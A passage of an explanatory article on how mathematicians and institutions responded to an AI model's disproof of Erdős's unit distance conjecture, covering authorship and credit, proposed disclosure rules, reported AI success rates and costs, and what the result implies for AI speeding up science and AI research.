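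Fortnow would also stop crediting the company once it releases a model, since the model is then a tool. He thinks someone outside OpenAI who solves an open problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, should disclose what the model did but need not make OpenAI a co-author. Cosmin Pohoata's paper on the minimal distance problem follows this practice. He is its only author, although GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the decisive idea. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes authorship depend on when a company releases its product, which has nothing to do with who had the ideas.

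Fortnow imagines a researcher who writes a paper with a student by email, each doing half the work, and then discovers that the student was mostly passing the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. He thinks the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to call the researcher the sole author.

Some mathematicians believe that an AI system which generates a valid proof should, in certain circumstances, count as its author. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, reports in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that several people declined to sign the declaration for this reason. The unit distance proof is a strong case for their view, since nobody at OpenAI suggested any of the ideas in it.

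The Declaration takes the opposite position, that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It argues that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. Harris calls this position a political statement and does not claim that it follows from the meaning of "author". In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, he describes the author as a social convention. If he is right, the question is which convention would serve mathematics best, and a philosophical account of what the model did would not answer it.

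András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether discoveries come from people, AI or both. He would not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman expects the number of AI proofs to grow faster than the number of human ones, which may unavoidably dilute the credit people receive.

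Much of this disagreement arises because an author line normally shows who had the ideas, who vouches for the result and whose career should benefit. For most papers these are the same people, but for the unit distance proof they are not. The companion paper credits each contribution separately, attributing the theorem to the model, the use of a single split prime to Sawin, and the older ideas to the people who published them. OpenAI could have done the same in its own paper by adding a paragraph on who ran the model, checked the answer and rewrote the proof. Thomas Bloom warns against overlooking the people who rewrote the proof, because those at OpenAI and those who wrote the companion paper improved it significantly.

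The prize raises a smaller version of the same question. Bloom writes that the AI has "unambiguously" solved a $500 Erdős problem. The prize was for settling the conjecture, so later improvements to the exponent don't qualify for it. Erdős could be generous about his offers. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* retells a story about Helmut Maier, who was giving Erdős a lift when he mentioned a theorem he had recently proved. Erdős wondered whether he had promised a prize for it, so the two drove to a library and found that he had promised $100. Unlike Maier, a model cannot own money, and Erdős, who died in 1996, left no instructions on whether the prize should then go to a company or its employees.

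### Rules and proposals

*An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026), a Science News article of June 8, was the clearest response to this case in the press. It presents the unit distance proof as correct but as a challenge to the mathematical norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

The Leiden Declaration came out on June 2, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but work on it had begun at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the text does not mention the unit distance problem. It contains 23 recommendations for mathematicians, their organizations and funders, and policymakers, and a separate appeal to AI companies. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports around 3,000 signatures by August. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls it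 "an excellent starting point".

OpenAI's handling of the unit distance proof meets some of these recommendations. The company disclosed its use of AI and had outsiders review the proof before the announcement, which the Declaration's drafters suggest as one possible safeguard. It did not name human authors who take responsibility. The drafters also ask authors to actively search for the sources of a result and to state openly when they cannot properly attribute an idea. OpenAI's paper meets the first request only in part and contains no such statement. The drafters accept press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer-reviewed publication but not as a substitute for it, so by their standard the publication of the result is still incomplete.

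Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, thinks the Declaration does not go far enough. He discusses the unit distance proof among other examples and proposes that anyone who reports a result from a language model should have to provide:

- an explanation written by people, including the significance of the result and its links to other work
- a formal proof that a computer can check
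- the exact prompts, the version of the model and any software that guided it

Boldt fears that prompting could become a secret art, like the work of alchemists or the sixteenth-century mathematicians who hid their solution of the cubic equation. He is right that OpenAI did not identify the model, but wrong that it did not reveal the prompt for the unit distance problem. OpenAI reprinted that prompt in full. The companion paper contains the explanation he asks for, and the complete formal proof followed in June.

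He expects authors to object that these demands are unfair, since other mathematicians do not have to meet them. He answers that people who report a model's results have done much less work and should meet a higher burden of proof. Such rules would also protect referees from a flood of quickly generated papers. His demands are feasible, at least for planned tests. The organizers of First Proof, who give AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, released all the prompts and guiding software from their second round in June.

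STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response to the wider use of AI in research, not to the unit distance proof in particular. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public from the start and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. A paper signed only "OpenAI" would therefore still need a person who could explain the proof.

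## What the result shows about AI speeding up research

OpenAI presented the disproof as evidence about research in general. It argues in its announcement that if a model can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. The company expects AI to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", most importantly in AI research.

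The argument depends on three claims:

- The model has these abilities and did not just get lucky once.
- The abilities carry over to other problems and subjects.
- Research is slow because such abilities are scarce, so supplying more of them would speed it up.

The disproof supports the claim about abilities, but more strongly for two of the three abilities than for the third. The model connected two distant subjects by applying class field towers to Erdős's problem, and outside experts accepted the proof. The proof is weaker evidence that the model can keep a long argument coherent, because it is only three pages long. The chain of thought was much longer, but mistakes and dead ends there don't affect the result as long as the final proof is right.

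Better evidence that AI can produce long arguments came on October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of results by a later internal model. One is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region in question. Lean has verified the proof, so the whole argument holds. OpenAI's paper also rules out Siegel zeros, which Sawin had named in May as an obstacle to finding the limits of his method.

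### How often the models succeed

One success cannot show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao described four weaknesses in the evidence about AI and research mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost. It is also unclear how much people guided the model and how much of the solution was already published. For the unit distance result, the prompt OpenAI published in May largely addresses how much people guided the model, but the other three weaknesses apply.

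The October release at least gives a success rate. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The zeta function result was an exception. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

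The success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems and on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues contrast it with 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3 per cent on Adamczewski and Bloom's Lean-only benchmark. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results it announced in August, which would be 2 per cent. These figures come from different sets of problems, so they do not show how quickly the models improved.

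AI attempts at research problems can be worthwhile even if many fail, as long as each one costs little. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000. Even the higher figure is a few months' salary for a postdoctoral researcher. Some problems cost far more. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

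A success rate of 6 per cent is much more useful to someone with a long list of problems than to someone with only one. At that rate, a company that welcomes a solution to any of 4,000 problems gets more than 200 theorems, while an engineer who needs the answer to one particular question will probably get nothing.

AI systems can succeed more often on the smaller questions that come up during research. In the second round of the First Proof test, at least one of the four AI systems gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of the ten problems, according to Scientific American. But the organizers already knew that each problem had a solution within reach, and a researcher with a new question doesn't know that. The systems also produced a lot of garbage, so the right answers were useful only to someone who could recognize them.

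### Whether the problems are typical

Erdős's problems suit AI better than most research questions do. The main reason, according to Quanta Magazine's August analysis, is that most of them are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. They also vary widely in difficulty, so even a fairly weak model could solve some of them. Most can be stated in a few lines and need no data, whereas a scientist often has to work out what the question is, which measurements would help and what would count as an answer.

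The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so AI's success is not limited to Erdős's favourite subjects. They include a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. In July Levent Alpöge also presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5, which is made by Anthropic rather than OpenAI. But all of these are precisely stated mathematical problems.

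The unit distance disproof was also a counterexample, which usually needs less theory than a proof. This is why Gowers was relieved in May. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

Even a general proof may be easier to find than the problem's reputation suggests. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to such problems. If most of AI's successes were of this kind, they would become less frequent once models had cleared the backlog of overlooked solutions. The backlog would have to be large, since the October model made progress on one problem in eleven. It also grows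 as models improve, because a better model can solve problems that an earlier one failed to solve.

### Checking and understanding

A success rate of 6 per cent is good enough in mathematics because wrong proofs are easy to reject. Lean can check a formal proof using only some computing power. A model can generate 17 hypotheses in biology as easily as 17 proofs, but somebody has to test them in a laboratory, and a clinical trial takes years regardless of who had the idea. Better reasoning can still help choose which experiments to do first, but it speeds up a science only to the extent that the time goes into thinking rather than experiments.

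People also have to understand a result before they can use it, and few results will get a companion paper by nine mathematicians. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people post AI-written and AI-checked papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read."

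In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of any October result. His example is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, that replaces the factor log n in the usual running time with (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a trillion data points, this would reduce the running time by less than one part in a trillion, even if the new algorithm added no other computation. But Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value.

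He mentions an alternative, letting AI models do the understanding too. The models have already begun to build on one another's results. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result, and that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two further results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Research can move faster if each step does not have to wait for a human reader, but an error can then spread further before anyone finds it.

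Lack of access to the model also limits the speed-up. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians question whether they can build on the October findings without the model that produced them. An advisory group of leading mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences faster. It also said it was working to release the model and would fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

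The unit distance result is the best example so far of people building quickly on an AI proof. The sum-product disproof was possible about a week later because the idea in the AI proof was short and leading experts had already explained it.

### Evidence from biology

Protein design tests more directly whether mathematical ability carries over to other sciences. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually leave to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarizes a news report in Nature.

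This supports OpenAI's claim about generality better than the unit distance proof does, because it comes from a laboratory science. But specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general-purpose model did not do all the work. Binding is also an early step, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a medicine. The tests do not measure how much time the models saved over the usual methods.

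### Evidence from AI research

Ideas in AI research are easier to test than ideas in biology and harder to test than ideas in mathematics. Researchers can try many of them on a computer, without a laboratory, but training a large model to see whether an idea works at full scale is slow and expensive.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much Claude contributed.

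The 26 per cent is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If Claude had done its share instantly, while the other 74 per cent took as long as before and had to be done in sequence, the whole would have gone 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people led. It could be smaller if people spent much of the time they saved on supervision, or if Claude's share included experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

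Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. AI can therefore do much of a laboratory's work without measurably changing the pace of progress.

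The company's own account soon became less clear. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The effect may have grown in the few weeks after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the report did. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but a steady trend up to October does not rule out a later change.

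Neither company's figures depend on the unit distance proof. They would be just as strong or weak if nobody had solved Erdős's problem.

### Who changed their forecasts

By itself, the May result justified only a modest change in forecasts of research speed. It showed that a general-purpose model could produce an important original proof without step-by-step human help, but not how often a model could do this, what it cost or whether the ability extended beyond mathematics. Most of the evidence on those questions came later, from the August and October results, the protein tests and the companies' measurements of their own work.

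The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI forecast in November 2026, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

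His inference is strongest for AI research that resembles mathematics, such as finding a better algorithm that a computer can test in minutes, and weaker where progress depends on large training runs or on deciding which questions are worth asking.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in the same month, but mainly for a different reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This estimate is closer to what they are forecasting than any theorem is, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

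The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The October results had been public for seven weeks by then, so the disagreement was no longer about whether AI could solve hard mathematical problems.
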